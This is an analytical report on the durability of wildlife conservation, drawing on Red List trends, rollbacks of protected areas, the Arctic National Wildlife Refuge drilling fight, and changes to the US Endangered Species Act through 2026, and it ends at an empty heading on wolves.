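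The Red List Index combines these category changes into a single measure of extinction risk. *Measuring trends in extinction risk*, a review of the index, describes a calculation of how the index would have changed without the improvements due to conservation. For birds, it fell by 0.49% between 1988 and 2008 and would otherwise have fallen by 0.58%, so by this measure conservation offset about a sixth of the decline. Bolam and colleagues' figures imply that conservation prevented between two-thirds and three-quarters of bird and mammal extinctions. The two calculations cover different years, and the first underestimates conservation's effect because it leaves out species whose status conservation kept from worsening. Even so, conservation seems to have been much better at preventing extinctions than at preventing the declines that lead to them.

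Part of the reason is geography. Simkins and colleagues found that recovering species are concentrated on islands and in small patches of habitat, where a few people can deal with the main threat. Clearing rats from an island can save a bird that lives nowhere else. Widespread animals face threats across whole continents, and most have no recovery team. Reducing threats over large areas would still not be enough for the rarest species. In *Threat reduction must be coupled with targeted recovery programmes*, Stewart, Venditti and colleagues (2025) calculated that removing every threat from at least half of each bird species' range would prevent only half of the extinctions they projected.

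A species can also count as recovered while its population is still small. Of the 33 species that recovered in Smith and colleagues' sample, only 11 now number 1,000 or more. The world's mountain gorillas together weigh about as much as 150 dairy cows.

In 2023 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute estimated that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, compared with 390 million for people and 630 million for livestock. On these figures, wild animals make up about 2% of the weight of all land mammals. Whales and other marine mammals add roughly 40 million tonnes. Critics used local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 land species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues replied in *Reply to Santini et al* (2024) that this estimate implied implausibly large populations, with about 85% of the weight in ten species. Even if the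 critics are right, people and livestock outweigh wild land mammals many times over.

The amount of wildlife lost is less certain. *Circling the drain* estimates that the world's vertebrates weighed about 300 million tonnes 11,000 years ago, when only about 4 million people were alive. By 2015 the total was 1,850 million tonnes, but wildlife made up only 1% of it, excluding birds, amphibians and seals. If these figures are right, wildlife has fallen by more than 90% by mass. However, *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who quote estimates for the distant past have largely ignored how uncertain those estimates are.

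While the mountain gorilla population grew, the population of its closest relative, Grauer's gorilla, fell by about 60% in roughly twenty years, according to Senckenberg. Fewer than 7,000 remain across the forests of eastern Congo, where mining, farming and armed conflict make protection difficult. Their numbers have stayed fairly stable in a few places where people have been able to keep protecting them, including a reserve that local communities manage.

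## How long protected areas stay protected

Protection achieves more the longer it lasts. *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions* compares where 483 species of land mammal lived in the 1970s with where they lived in 2015. Mammals disappeared half as often from land protected continuously since the 1970s as from similar land that was never protected, and less often than from similar land protected later. Much therefore depends on whether governments keep their parks, and the people who pass a law creating a park, or their successors, can usually change it.

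### Downgrading, downsizing and degazettement

Downgrading means relaxing the rules on what people may do in a protected area without changing its boundaries. The US Congress downgraded Yosemite National Park in 1892 by allowing wagon roads to be built there.

Downsizing means removing protection from part of an area, as Oman did with its Arabian oryx sanctuary. In 2017 President Trump cut Bears Ears National Monument in Utah by 85%, the largest reduction of protected land in American history according to PADDDtracker, a public database of such changes. President Biden restored the old boundaries in 2021.

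Cambodia created the Snuol Wildlife Sanctuary in 1993, loosened its rules or shrank it 24 times, and abolished it in 2018, according to *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement in Cambodia* (Nuttall et al., 2023). Degazettement means abolishing a protected area.

Researchers use the acronym PADDD for all of these changes. "Rollback" is a plainer word for the same thing.

### How often governments roll protection back

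The fullest count comes from Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (*Science*, 2019). They searched legal archives and consulted experts in the United States and the nine countries of Amazonia. They added records from 66 other countries, some from similar searches and some from chance finds and volunteers' reports.

Between 1892 and 2018, governments in 73 countries rolled back protections for protected areas 3,749 times. They loosened the rules in 2,705 cases (downgrading), shrank the protected area in 698 (downsizing) and abolished it in 346 (degazettement). They removed protection from 519,857 square kilometres and loosened the rules on 1,659,972. Some places are counted in both figures, so the total area affected was slightly under 2 million square kilometres, about the size of Mexico.

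Protected areas now cover roughly 23 million square kilometres of land and inland water, and the area that lost protection equals about 2% of that. Over the whole period, governments added far more protected land than they removed.

Governments usually rolled back protections to free land for other uses, and seldom out of any wish to harm wildlife. Golden Kroner and colleagues could identify the cause of 3,015 rollbacks. Of these, 62% made way for industrial-scale extraction and development, such as mines, oil wells, plantations, dams and roads, and another 28% resulted from local people's need for land or their claims to it. Governments later reversed 24% of all enacted rollbacks and offset 5% by protecting land elsewhere.

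Counting rollbacks can mislead because it gives each one the same weight. Of the 269 rollbacks in the United States, 186 came from a single rule. In 2016 the National Park Service provisionally allowed Native American tribes to gather plants in parks for traditional purposes if this had no significant ecological impact. The rule counts as a separate downgrade in every park it affected, although it probably did little harm and restored a practice the tribes had lost when the parks were created. Only 34 of the American rollbacks were for industrial-scale projects. Worldwide, 89% of rollbacks came from legal changes that affected several protected areas at once, so the total depends heavily on how governments write their laws.

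The dates of the recorded rollbacks are also uncertain evidence that governments' commitment fell sharply. Governments enacted 78% of the rollbacks after 1999, but there were many more protected areas to roll back by then, and researchers can find recent legal documents more easily than old ones.

Missing records, on the other hand, make the problem look smaller than it is. The global database listed a single rollback in Myanmar until a search of the country's archives and official notices, reported in *Protected Areas Under Threat* (2025), found 73 in 20 of its 46 protected areas. One of those areas, Pidaung Wildlife Sanctuary, had lost 83% of its land. *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas* checked the world database of protected areas against Ethiopian records and had to delete 12 areas that the country had already abolished. Earlier archival searches had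 found rollbacks in 20% of Australia's protected areas on land and 43% of those in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

By 2021 the global database contained 4,962 events in 78 countries, though this total seems to include proposals that governments never enacted. *Protected Areas Under Threat* analysed the rollbacks enacted from 1989 to 2020 for which it had usable data, excluding any that governments had reversed. Downgrades, which permit more activities inside a park, accounted for 89% of the area affected, while degazettements, which abolish the park, accounted for only 1.4%.

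It is harder to establish how much damage a rollback does. Forest loss accelerated in Peru and peninsular Malaysia after governments shrank or abolished protected areas. In Brazil, however, areas were most likely to lose land or protection where people had already cleared a lot of forest. Some rollbacks cause damage, but in other cases the government is acknowledging that its protection had already failed.

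### The Arctic National Wildlife Refuge

The Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in north-eastern Alaska is about the size of Scotland. Caribou calve on its coastal plain and polar bears den there. The US Geological Survey's mean estimate of the recoverable oil under federal land on the plain is 7.7 billion barrels, a little more than the country used in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arctic National Wildlife Refuge* (2025).

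In 1980 Congress banned oil and gas development in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge unless a later Congress authorised it. It also designated much of the original refuge as wilderness, a stricter form of protection, but left out the coastal plain. Supporters of drilling therefore had a reason to keep seeking approval, and *Arctic National Wildlife Refuge (ANWR)* (Corn, 2016) lists their main attempts.

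In 1991 a majority of senators voted to move ahead with an energy bill that would have opened the plain, but they had only 50 of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Supporters then turned to budget bills, which opponents cannot filibuster. Both houses passed one in 1995, but President Clinton vetoed it. In 2003 the Senate voted 52 to 48 against using the budget to open the refuge. Two years later it voted the other way, but 24 House Republicans objected and the final bill left drilling out. That December, Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska attached the plan to a military funding bill, hoping that opponents would not dare to block it, but they did, and his side fell four votes short of the 60 it needed.

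Golden Kroner and colleagues count 114 unsuccessful proposals over 30 years to allow drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. In December 2017, Congress approved drilling there as part of a tax law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

Defenders of the refuge had to defeat every drilling proposal, because supporters needed only one to succeed. If each proposal had only a 2% chance of success, the chance that 115 in a row would fail would be 0.98^115, or about 10%. The 2% is invented, and the real attempts were not independent, since many were near-copies of one another and never came to a vote. But the calculation shows how a protection that looks secure in any given year can be likely to fall within a few decades.

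The losing side can also try again, as conservationists have since 2017. The new law required two sales of drilling leases, and the government held the first in January 2021. Later that year the Biden administration suspended work on the leases, and in 2023 it cancelled the seven that companies had not already given up. It held the second sale in January 2025, on stricter terms, and nobody bid. President Trump rescinded the cancellations when he returned to office that month, and in March a federal court also overturned them because the government had not obtained the required court order.

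Supporters of drilling then made their gains harder to undo. A July 2025 law requires four more lease sales by 2035, each offering at least 400,000 acres, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Going, Going, Gone!*. In December 2025 Congress repealed the Biden administration's stricter leasing plan, by 49 votes to 45 in the Senate. It used the Congressional Review Act, which prevents any later administration from issuing a substantially similar plan, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Republicans Send Alaska Oil, Gas Leasing Boost to Trump* (2025) reported. A future president could restore the plan only if Congress passed a new law.

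Even so, nobody had begun drilling by June 2026, mainly because oil companies have shown little interest. *Arctic National Wildlife Refuge (ANWR)* (Comay, Ratner and Crafton, 2018) cited an official forecast that the first two lease sales would bring the federal government $1.1 billion. The first drew $14.4 million in winning bids and the second drew nothing. At the third, in June 2026, the government offered 58 tracts and leased five, for $3.7 million. *Limited interest in latest oil and gas lease sale* (Bohrer, 2026) reports that the only bidders were a development corporation owned by the state of Alaska and a company called Hex Energy. The refuge is remote, drilling in the Arctic is expensive, and lawsuits are still pending. For now these obstacles protect the coastal plain more effectively than the law does, but that could change with the price of oil. Companies do want oil from elsewhere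 in northern Alaska, where a lease sale in March 2026 raised a record $163.7 million.

The state corporation is now preparing to look for oil. In November 2026 the US Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to let it run seismic surveys on the plain during the coming winter, with heavy vehicles, aircraft and camps for nearly 400 workers. The Alaska Wilderness League, which opposes drilling, says in its statement *Arctic Refuge Oil Push Puts Polar Bears at Risk* (Semanco, 2026) that the agency expects ten cases of disturbance to polar bears and two that could involve injury. The agency also found in its modelling that cubs might die if the noise drove a mother from her den.

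Alaska Natives disagree about whether to develop the plain. The Gwich'in, who depend on the caribou, consider it sacred and want it closed permanently. Leaders in Kaktovik, the only community inside the refuge, want the jobs and revenue and regard development as a matter of self-determination.

The federal government has also loosened protection elsewhere in Alaska. In 2026 the Interior Department transferred over 2 million acres along the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline to the state. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Waves Through Trump’s Massive Public Land Giveaway in Alaska* (2026) says the land had been protected for more than 50 years and that the transfer would allow mines and a road to reach them. In July a federal court dismissed parts of a lawsuit against the transfer. Law360's *Enviro Group, Feds End Suit Over Alaska Refuge Road Work* says an environmental group has agreed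 to drop its suit over a land exchange that will allow a road across another refuge, Izembek.

### Estimating the hazard rate

Golden Kroner and colleagues' data on Amazonia allow a rough estimate of the yearly chance of a rollback (the hazard rate). Between 1961 and 2017, governments there rolled back protection in 245 areas, or 12% of those that states had designated. To estimate the yearly rate, I assume the areas were 25 years old on average.

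If 88% of areas got through 25 years untouched, the share that gets through any one year is 0.88^(1/25), or about 99.5%. The hazard rate is therefore about 0.5% a year. At that rate:

- 60% of areas would remain untouched after a century (0.88^4).
- Fewer than 1% would remain untouched after a millennium (0.88^40).

The share of areas remaining untouched after a century would be 43% assuming the average area had existed for 15 years, and 73% assuming 40 years.

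Whether the rate stays constant matters even more over long periods. Suppose it starts at about 0.5% and falls smoothly, halving every century. The yearly risks then add up to a finite total of 0.0051 × 100 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.74, and the share of areas that governments never touch is e^−0.74, or about 48%. With this falling rate, 69% of areas are untouched after one century and about half after ten, compared with 60% and almost none if the rate stays constant.

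Governments in Amazonia have rolled back protection more often since the 1960s, so the record so far shows no sign of a falling rate. There is still some reason to expect one. In the tropics, governments are more likely to roll back protection in large areas near towns and cities. Once they have done so, more of the remaining areas are remote ones that nobody has much reason to disturb, so the average risk falls even though no single area has become safer.

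"Affected" also covers much milder outcomes than destruction. Of the 440 rollbacks in Amazonia, 322 were downgrades, 86 were downsizings and 32 were degazettements. Governments later reversed 67% of the rollbacks, by withdrawing the permission they had given or by creating new protected areas. The next table repeats the calculation for more serious outcomes. It keeps the assumed age of 25 years, and also assumes that there are about 2,000 areas and that reversals were spread evenly among the affected ones.

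| Outcome | Share of areas by 2017 | Hazard rate per year | Areas that avoid it for 100 years | Areas that avoid it for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rollback | 12% | 0.5% | 60% | under 1% |
| A rollback that no government reversed | 4% | 0.16% | 85% | 20% |
| Degazettement, even if later reversed | 1.6% | 0.06% | 94% | 53% |

On these figures, an Amazonian park is likely to exist in some form for centuries but unlikely to keep its original rules and boundaries throughout. The thousand-year column is speculative, because it extrapolates from less than sixty years of data to a period longer than any of these countries has existed.

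Reversing a loss of protection seems to help. In 1905 Congress removed about 30% of Yosemite to allow logging and mining, and later restored protection to some of that land. The forests that never regained protection are more fragmented today than those that regained it. But withdrawing a mining permit cannot bring back forest already cleared for a mine.

Countries also vary widely around the average. Colombia rolled back protection in 85% of its areas and Peru in 43%, mostly through changes to national laws that covered many parks at once, while Guyana and Suriname enacted no rollbacks. Having many parks therefore gave Colombia little insurance against rollbacks. A low figure can also reflect weak rules. Bolivia lets companies extract resources from some of its protected areas from the day it creates them, so a permit to drill for oil in one of its national parks does not count as a rollback.

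### Protection that lapses without a change in the law

The Amazonian calculation covers only changes in the law. Protection can also end while the law stays the same, because rangers stop patrolling or a grant runs out. Conservationists have complained for decades about "paper parks", which exist in law but have little or no management.

*Conservation abandonment is a policy blind spot* (Pienkowski, Clark and colleagues, 2025) uses "conservation abandonment" for both legal rollbacks and cases where the people responsible stop doing the work. Thomas Pienkowski came across the second kind in Uganda, where the government had agreed with local communities to manage forests jointly. He recalls in *Does Conservation Last?* that the agreements were still in force on paper, but many residents had never heard of them or thought they had ended.

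Matthew Clark, the other lead author, says emerging evidence suggests that at least a third of conservation programmes end within a few years of starting. If "a few years" means five, about 8% of the remaining programmes end each year, which is about sixteen times the rate of legal rollback in Amazonia. The comparison is loose, because the two figures cover different kinds of conservation and new projects probably fail more often than established ones.

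The evidence for the one-third figure is also thin. Grimwood reports in *Imperial study highlights overlooked crisis of conservation abandonment* that, by experts' estimates, about a third of the community conservation groups in parts of southern and eastern Africa signed up and later stopped managing their land or wildlife. In Chile, 22% of the fishing territories the government assigned to local communities were later discontinued. These figures cover particular schemes in particular places, and there is almost no systematic information about the rest. Some projects may only appear to have ended, because donors prefer to fund new ideas and conservationists sometimes present the same work as a new project when a grant runs out.

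Abandoning a conservation project is not always a loss. Pienkowski argues that people should end projects that don't work or that violate local people's rights, and that some projects are no longer necessary because the threat has gone. But hardly anyone keeps track of which projects have been abandoned. Official reports often still count them, so governments may overstate how much of the world's land is being conserved. The target of conserving 30% of land and sea by 2030 gives governments much more reason to announce new areas than to check on old ones.

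Weak enforcement can have the same effect as a change in the law. Jair Bolsonaro's government in Brazil relaxed enforcement of environmental rules, and outsiders moved into Indigenous forests in large numbers. Canadian officials allowed exploratory oil drilling across 26,450 square kilometres of a marine area that the country counted towards its conservation total.

Foreign aid for conservation is especially fragile because a single government can withdraw it from many countries at once. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid, and by July it had closed the US Agency for International Development, a major funder of conservation in poorer countries. The cuts took more than $365 million from international conservation, according to the University of Sydney. This is less than half a percent of even the conservative estimate of annual world spending on conservation,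 but nearly five times the $77 million a year that Guénard and colleagues traced to projects for particular species. Where no other donor stepped in, many projects shrank or stopped. The administration was cutting foreign aid in general, and its decision had little to do with the wildlife that lost protection.

Some conservationists want to replace short grants with trust funds that would pay for a park indefinitely. Money alone may not be enough, though, and local people often had a stake in the projects that have lasted. In Belize, a conservation trust began helping farmers grow cacao in the shade of forest trees. Nearly 15 years later the farmers still do it, because they can sell the beans to speciality chocolate makers.

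Cambodia offers a closer comparison. Keo Seima Wildlife Sanctuary is in the same network of protected areas as Snuol, but the government took only about 10% of its land. Nuttall and colleagues attribute part of the difference to secure Indigenous land rights in Keo Seima, and stress the value of on-site staff who can monitor conditions and challenge proposed rollbacks. Two cases can't establish the cause, since the sanctuaries differed in other ways too. But *Protected Areas Under Threat*, which reviews research from several continents, similarly concludes that governments find it harder to roll back protection where local people have clear rights to the land, take part in decisions about it and can go to court.

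## The US Endangered Species Act from 1973 to 2026

The US Endangered Species Act protects listed animals anywhere in the country, including on private land, whereas a park protects only the animals inside its boundaries. The Senate passed the Act by 92 votes to 0, and the House approved the final text by 355 to 4. President Nixon signed it in December 1973, and it is still in force.

### How the act works

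The Fish and Wildlife Service administers the act for land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service for most marine ones. The agencies list a species as "endangered" if it is in danger of extinction across all or a significant part of its range, and as "threatened" if it is likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. They must base these decisions on scientific evidence alone, without weighing the cost. The act first covered close to 100 species, and National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026) puts today's total at more than 2,200 animals and plants, including foreign species.

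Officials also designate "critical habitat", the areas a species needs to recover. Here they do consider costs, and they may exclude an area unless excluding it would cause the species to go extinct.

Listing an endangered animal has two main legal effects. The first is that nobody may "take" the animal. The act defines this as to "harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture, or collect" it, or to try to. Offenders face fines and prison, and private citizens can sue them, according to the National Law Review.

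For about 50 years, the regulations defined "harm" to include destroying habitat if this actually killed or injured protected animals, for example by stopping them from breeding or feeding. A timber company could break the law by felling the trees where spotted owls nested, even if no logger touched an owl. Since 1982, landowners have been able to apply for a permit to harm some animals during lawful work if they submit a plan to limit the damage.

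The second effect applies only to federal agencies. They must make sure that nothing they do, fund or permit is likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species or destroy its critical habitat. An agency planning a dam consults one of the two wildlife services, which writes a "biological opinion" on the likely effects. If the service expects the project to jeopardise a species, it suggests alternatives that would avoid this. The duty also affects private projects that need federal money or permits.

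### The snail darter

In August 1973, a few months before Nixon signed the act, the zoologist David Etnier was snorkelling in the Little Tennessee River when he caught a fish he didn't recognise. It was about three inches long and ate snails on clean gravel shoals, so he named it the snail darter. Downstream, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, had been building the Tellico Dam since 1967. The dam would turn the river into a lake, where the darter could not breed.

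The Fish and Wildlife Service listed the snail darter as endangered in 1975. Hiram Hill, a law student, and his professor Zygmunt Plater then helped bring a lawsuit against the Tellico Dam. Many of the dam's opponents cared at least as much about the valley's farms and old Cherokee towns as about the fish, but the fish gave them a legal case.

The trial judge agreed that the dam would probably wipe out the only known population, but refused to stop a project so close to completion. An appeals court overruled him. In June 1978 the Supreme Court upheld that ruling by six votes to three, although the government had spent more than $100 million on the dam. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to reverse the trend towards extinction "whatever the cost", and that judges had no authority to decide that a particular species wasn't worth the expense.

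Congress responded within five months by creating the Endangered Species Committee, which can exempt a project from the act. It is nicknamed the God Squad because it can allow a species to die out. Its permanent members are six senior federal officials, including the secretaries of the interior and agriculture and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. The president appoints another member from each affected state. An exemption needs at least five votes. Under the normal procedure, the committee must find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that it matters to a region or the nation, and that its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course of action that would preserve the species.

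Congress told the committee to consider the Tellico Dam first. In January 1979 the committee voted unanimously against an exemption, mainly because the dam was a bad investment. Charles Schultze, an economist on the committee, pointed out that even though the project was 95% complete, its total benefits didn't justify the cost of finishing it.

The dam's supporters went back to Congress. In June 1979 John Duncan, a Tennessee congressman, offered an amendment to a large spending bill that ordered the Tennessee Valley Authority to finish the dam regardless of the Endangered Species Act or any other law. House members agreed to skip the reading of the amendment and approved it within about a minute. The Senate accepted the exemption in September by 48 votes to 44, and President Carter signed the bill. The agency closed the dam's gates in November.

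The snail darter survived. Biologists had already moved several hundred to the Hiwassee River, where they bred, and from 1980 researchers found other populations. The Fish and Wildlife Service reclassified the fish as threatened in 1984 and delisted it in 2022. Congress knew about the transplanted fish when it voted, but it could not have known about the populations found later, which made the species much safer.

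In January 2025 a team led by the Yale biologist Thomas Near reported in *Current Biology* that the snail darter is not a distinct species but an eastern population of the stargazing darter, which lives in Arkansas and Missouri. The team based this conclusion on the fish's DNA and anatomy. Plater objected that the researchers were too ready to merge species. If Near's team is right, the dam threatened only one population of a species. That might not have changed the lawsuit, though, because the 1973 act also allowed officials to list separate populations of an animal.

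### The committee's other decisions before 2026

On the day it refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, the committee exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, which threatened to reduce the flow to a stretch of river in Nebraska where whooping cranes rest on migration. The builders had already agreed to limit their water use and to pay $7.5 million into a fund for the cranes' habitat. The committee made this settlement a condition of the exemption.

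In 1992 the committee exempted 13 of 44 federal timber sales in Oregon that threatened the northern spotted owl. Environmental groups alleged that White House staff had improperly lobbied committee members, and an appeals court ordered an inquiry. The Clinton administration then dropped the exemption request, so the exemption was never used.

The committee granted no further exemptions for 34 years. One reason is that biological opinions seldom block a project. In 2015 Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li of Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, examined more than 88,000 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service had carried out over seven years. They found that none had stopped a project or forced major changes to one because the service expected the project to jeopardise a species. Their figures don't include plans that developers changed or dropped before consulting the service, or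 the cost of waiting for an answer.

### The Gulf exemption and Rice's whale

Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf of Mexico. Scientists recognised it as a separate species in 2021, and government biologists think about 50 remain, according to OPB's *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (2026). In May 2025 the fisheries service concluded that collisions with oil industry ships were likely to jeopardise the whale's survival, and it proposed measures to prevent the collisions.

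On 13 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth notified Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who chairs the committee, that oil and gas activities in the Gulf needed an exemption for national security reasons. The act says the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the defense secretary makes such a finding, but none had ever done so. The Center for Biological Diversity asked a court to postpone the committee's meeting, but a federal judge refused, Newsday reported.

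The committee unanimously approved the exemption on 31 March. Its order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), covers all exploration, development and production under the federal offshore oil and gas programme in the Gulf, for as long as those activities last. For these activities, federal agencies no longer have to consult the wildlife services or avoid jeopardising a species, and the ban on take no longer applies. Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp (2026), in *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*, call it the broadest exemption in the act's history.

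The committee concluded that the usual tests didn't apply when the defense secretary had made a finding. Its members therefore did not have to ask whether there was an alternative to the drilling or whether its benefits outweighed the loss of a species. Their predecessors had asked both questions about the Tellico Dam.

Hegseth told the committee about Iran's efforts to block shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the world's busiest oil route. But his finding focused on environmental groups' lawsuits challenging the biological opinions on Gulf drilling, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*. Burgum said that energy supplies must not be "held hostage by ongoing litigation" (Good Morning America, 2026).

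Earthjustice, which represents several environmental groups, replied in a legal complaint that Hegseth had given no evidence of a real conflict between drilling and the act, only the possibility that a court might one day restrict the industry. It adds in *We're Suing the Trump Administration for Greenlighting Extinction in the Gulf* that the government has never rejected a Gulf oil project because of the act, and that the act places no burdensome requirements on the industry.

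If that is true, the exemption also changes little in the short term. The order keeps the precautions that were already part of the drilling programme. But the act can no longer force the government to add new ones, which is the greater loss to the whale. If more whales die, the agencies don't have to consult the fisheries service again, and nobody can use the act to demand slower ships. With about 50 animals left, a few extra deaths could determine whether the species survives. Patrick Parenteau, an emeritus professor at Vermont Law School, told OPB that President Trump could become the first person "to knowingly extirpate a species from the face of the earth".

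The exemption soon ended one of the lawsuits that Hegseth had cited as a threat. On 24 June a federal judge in Maryland dismissed a challenge to the 2025 biological opinion (Farah 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after 'God Squad'*). Lawyers at Holland & Knight explain in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas* that the case had become moot because the groups that sued had asked for a better analysis under the act, which no longer required any.

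Other groups are challenging the exemption itself, and part of the dispute is over which court can hear their cases. The Center for Biological Diversity sued in a trial court in Washington, and the National Wildlife Federation and four other groups filed in the appeals court there. The Justice Department argues that only appeals courts can review the exemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *'God Squad' Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues* (2026), and the committee's order names the two appeals courts that cover the Gulf states.

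Meanwhile, the government has kept selling oil leases in the Gulf, offering more than 81 million acres in August 2026 in its third sale in nine months. Environmental groups sued over that sale in November, citing the risk to Rice's whale, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Third Gulf Oil Lease Sale Held Without Environmental Review* (2026). Three days later, WORLD's *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (2026) reported that the industry's opponents had lost another case.

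### The new meaning of "harm"

In July 2026 the two wildlife services rescinded their definition of harm, effective 14 September. They now hold that a person "takes" an animal only by an act aimed directly and intentionally at a particular animal. Under this interpretation, a company that cuts down a forest where owls live for timber no longer breaks the ban on take, even if the owls die as a result.

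In the Federal Register's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Rescinding the Definition of "Harm"* (2026), the services argue that "harm" should have a similar meaning to the other verbs in the list, such as "hunt", "shoot" and "trap", which describe things people do to an animal on purpose. They add that Congress dealt with habitat elsewhere in the act, by restricting federal agencies and letting the government buy land.

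The Supreme Court considered this argument in 1995, in a case brought by landowners and logging interests, and upheld the broad definition by six votes to three. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in his dissent that the definition would ruin even "the simplest farmer who finds his land conscripted to national zoological use". The services have now adopted Scalia's reading. They argue that they can do so because the majority found only that the broad definition was reasonable, at a time when courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, and now looks for the law's single best meaning.

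Critics answer that the 1995 majority relied on the act's wording and purpose as well as on deference, and that *Loper Bright* expressly left earlier rulings of this kind in place. The permits that Congress created in 1982 also count against the administration's position, because they allow people to harm animals by accident in the course of other work. This suggests that Congress thought the ban covered some unintended harm. The services reply that the permits still have a use, for instance when fishermen inevitably catch endangered fish along with the ones they want.

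The administration also has an economic case. Burgum said the change respects private property and gives landowners certainty, according to NPR's *Environmental groups sue government to stop a big change* (2026). Some evidence suggests that the old rule could backfire. In 2003 the economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found that forest owners in North Carolina were more likely to cut their trees, and to cut them young, if endangered red-cockaded woodpeckers lived nearby. The owners seem to have been removing the old pines before the birds could move in and make cutting them illegal. The government later offered such landowners agreements that protected them from new restrictions if they helped the woodpeckers.

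But habitat loss is one of the main threats to listed species, and the rest of the act does much less about it on private land. In 1994 Congress's auditors found that about two-thirds of listed species had more than 60% of their habitat on nonfederal land. If a project there needs no federal permit or money, the duty of federal agencies doesn't apply. The government can buy the land, but only if it has the money and the owner agrees to sell.

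The new rule leaves existing permits in force, although the services acknowledge that some holders may give theirs up to avoid paying for conservation work. The Center for Biological Diversity and eight other groups sued on the day the rule was published. Their statement, *Lawsuit Seeks to Protect America's Wildlife From Trump Administration*, lists manatees, Canada lynx and northern spotted owls among the animals at risk. The National Law Review's *Habitat Modification is No Longer Prohibited "Take" Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) reports three suits within days. State attorneys general filed more on 9 September (Jones, 2026, *ESA Legal Challenges Test Species Protections*). By October the Justice Department was defending the rule (Fortozo, 2026, *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition*), and the courts had not yet settled the question.

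The Fish and Wildlife Service announced two further changes in July. It will no longer automatically give threatened animals the same protection as endangered ones, and will write separate rules for each species instead. It also has more freedom to leave places out of critical habitat for economic or security reasons. Burgum said in the agency's *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform* (2026) that opponents of development had "weaponized" the act to stop almost any new project. That claim is hard to reconcile with Malcom and Li's figures. The first Trump administration had made similar changes in 2019 and 2020, and the Biden administration had reversed many of them.

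### Weakening the act without repealing it

In April 2026 Republican leaders in the House hoped to pass a bill that would have written many of these changes into the act, but they couldn't find enough support to hold a vote. The act's opponents have had more success with methods that don't change its text.

Exemptions from the committee were supposed to be hard to get, but the security clause lets the defense secretary alone require the committee to grant one. The Gulf exemption may encourage later defense secretaries to use the clause for mines, pipelines or power plants, unless the courts limit its use.

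Reinterpreting the act affects far more species and is quicker, since the executive branch can change a definition without Congress. A later administration can usually change it back, as Biden's did. The new reading of "harm" could last longer, because if the Supreme Court rules that Scalia's reading is the best one, no future administration will be able to restore the old definition unless Congress amends the act.

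Congress has often made exceptions for particular species or projects, as it did for the Tellico Dam. In 1988 it allowed telescopes to be built on an Arizona mountain where an endangered squirrel lived. In 2011 it removed wolves in the northern Rockies from the endangered species list. Since 2014 it has forbidden the Fish and Wildlife Service to spend money on listing the greater sage-grouse, a bird whose range overlaps with oil fields and ranches. In 2022 it delayed until the end of 2028 new limits on the lobster fishery, whose ropes can entangle North Atlantic right whales. Most of these measures were part of large spending bills, so a member who objected would have had to vote against funding the government.

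### How many listed species have died out

The act's defenders often point out that few of the species it protects have died out. *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not* (Bittel, 2026), an article for the Natural Resources Defense Council, puts the number at 32 of about 1,700 since 1973, or 1.9%.

That figure makes the act look worse than it was in one respect, because many of the 32 were probably gone before it could help them. The Scioto madtom, a small catfish from Ohio, was last seen in 1957. The government listed it in 1975 and declared it extinct in 2023. To estimate how many extinctions the act had prevented, Greenwald and colleagues sorted listed species by when they were last seen. As of 2019, only four had definitely died out after gaining protection, and another 22 might have. A further 71 were extinct or possibly extinct, but were last seen before they were protected.

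The 1.9% figure can't show how many species the act saved, because some of the survivors would have survived anyway. It also leaves out species that went extinct while waiting to be listed. Finally, a species counts as a survivor no matter how rare it is, as Rice's whale currently does.

Burgum said instead that nearly 97% of the species ever listed are still on the list, and that officials should measure success by recovery. This is a fair point about what the act has achieved but weak evidence that its protections are too strict, because most species are listed very late. In 1993 David Wilcove and colleagues found that the typical listed animal species was down to about 1,000 individuals when it gained protection, and the typical plant to fewer than 120. Populations that small can take decades to recover even if the threats to them stop.

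The extinction count will also be slow to reflect the changes of 2026, because officials usually wait many years after the last sighting before they declare a species extinct, as with the madtom, for which they waited 66 years.

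## How protection changes when people's values change

In October 1945 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reported on what it called a "relentless war against predators" in the American West. Its hunters and their local partners had killed 112,451 animals in a year, including 1,365 wolves. The total since 1915 was about 1.8 million, mostly coyotes. In 1995 the same agency caught wolves in Canada and released them in Yellowstone. People could have exterminated wolves then at least as easily as in 1945, but many no longer wanted to.

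### Wolves in the United States

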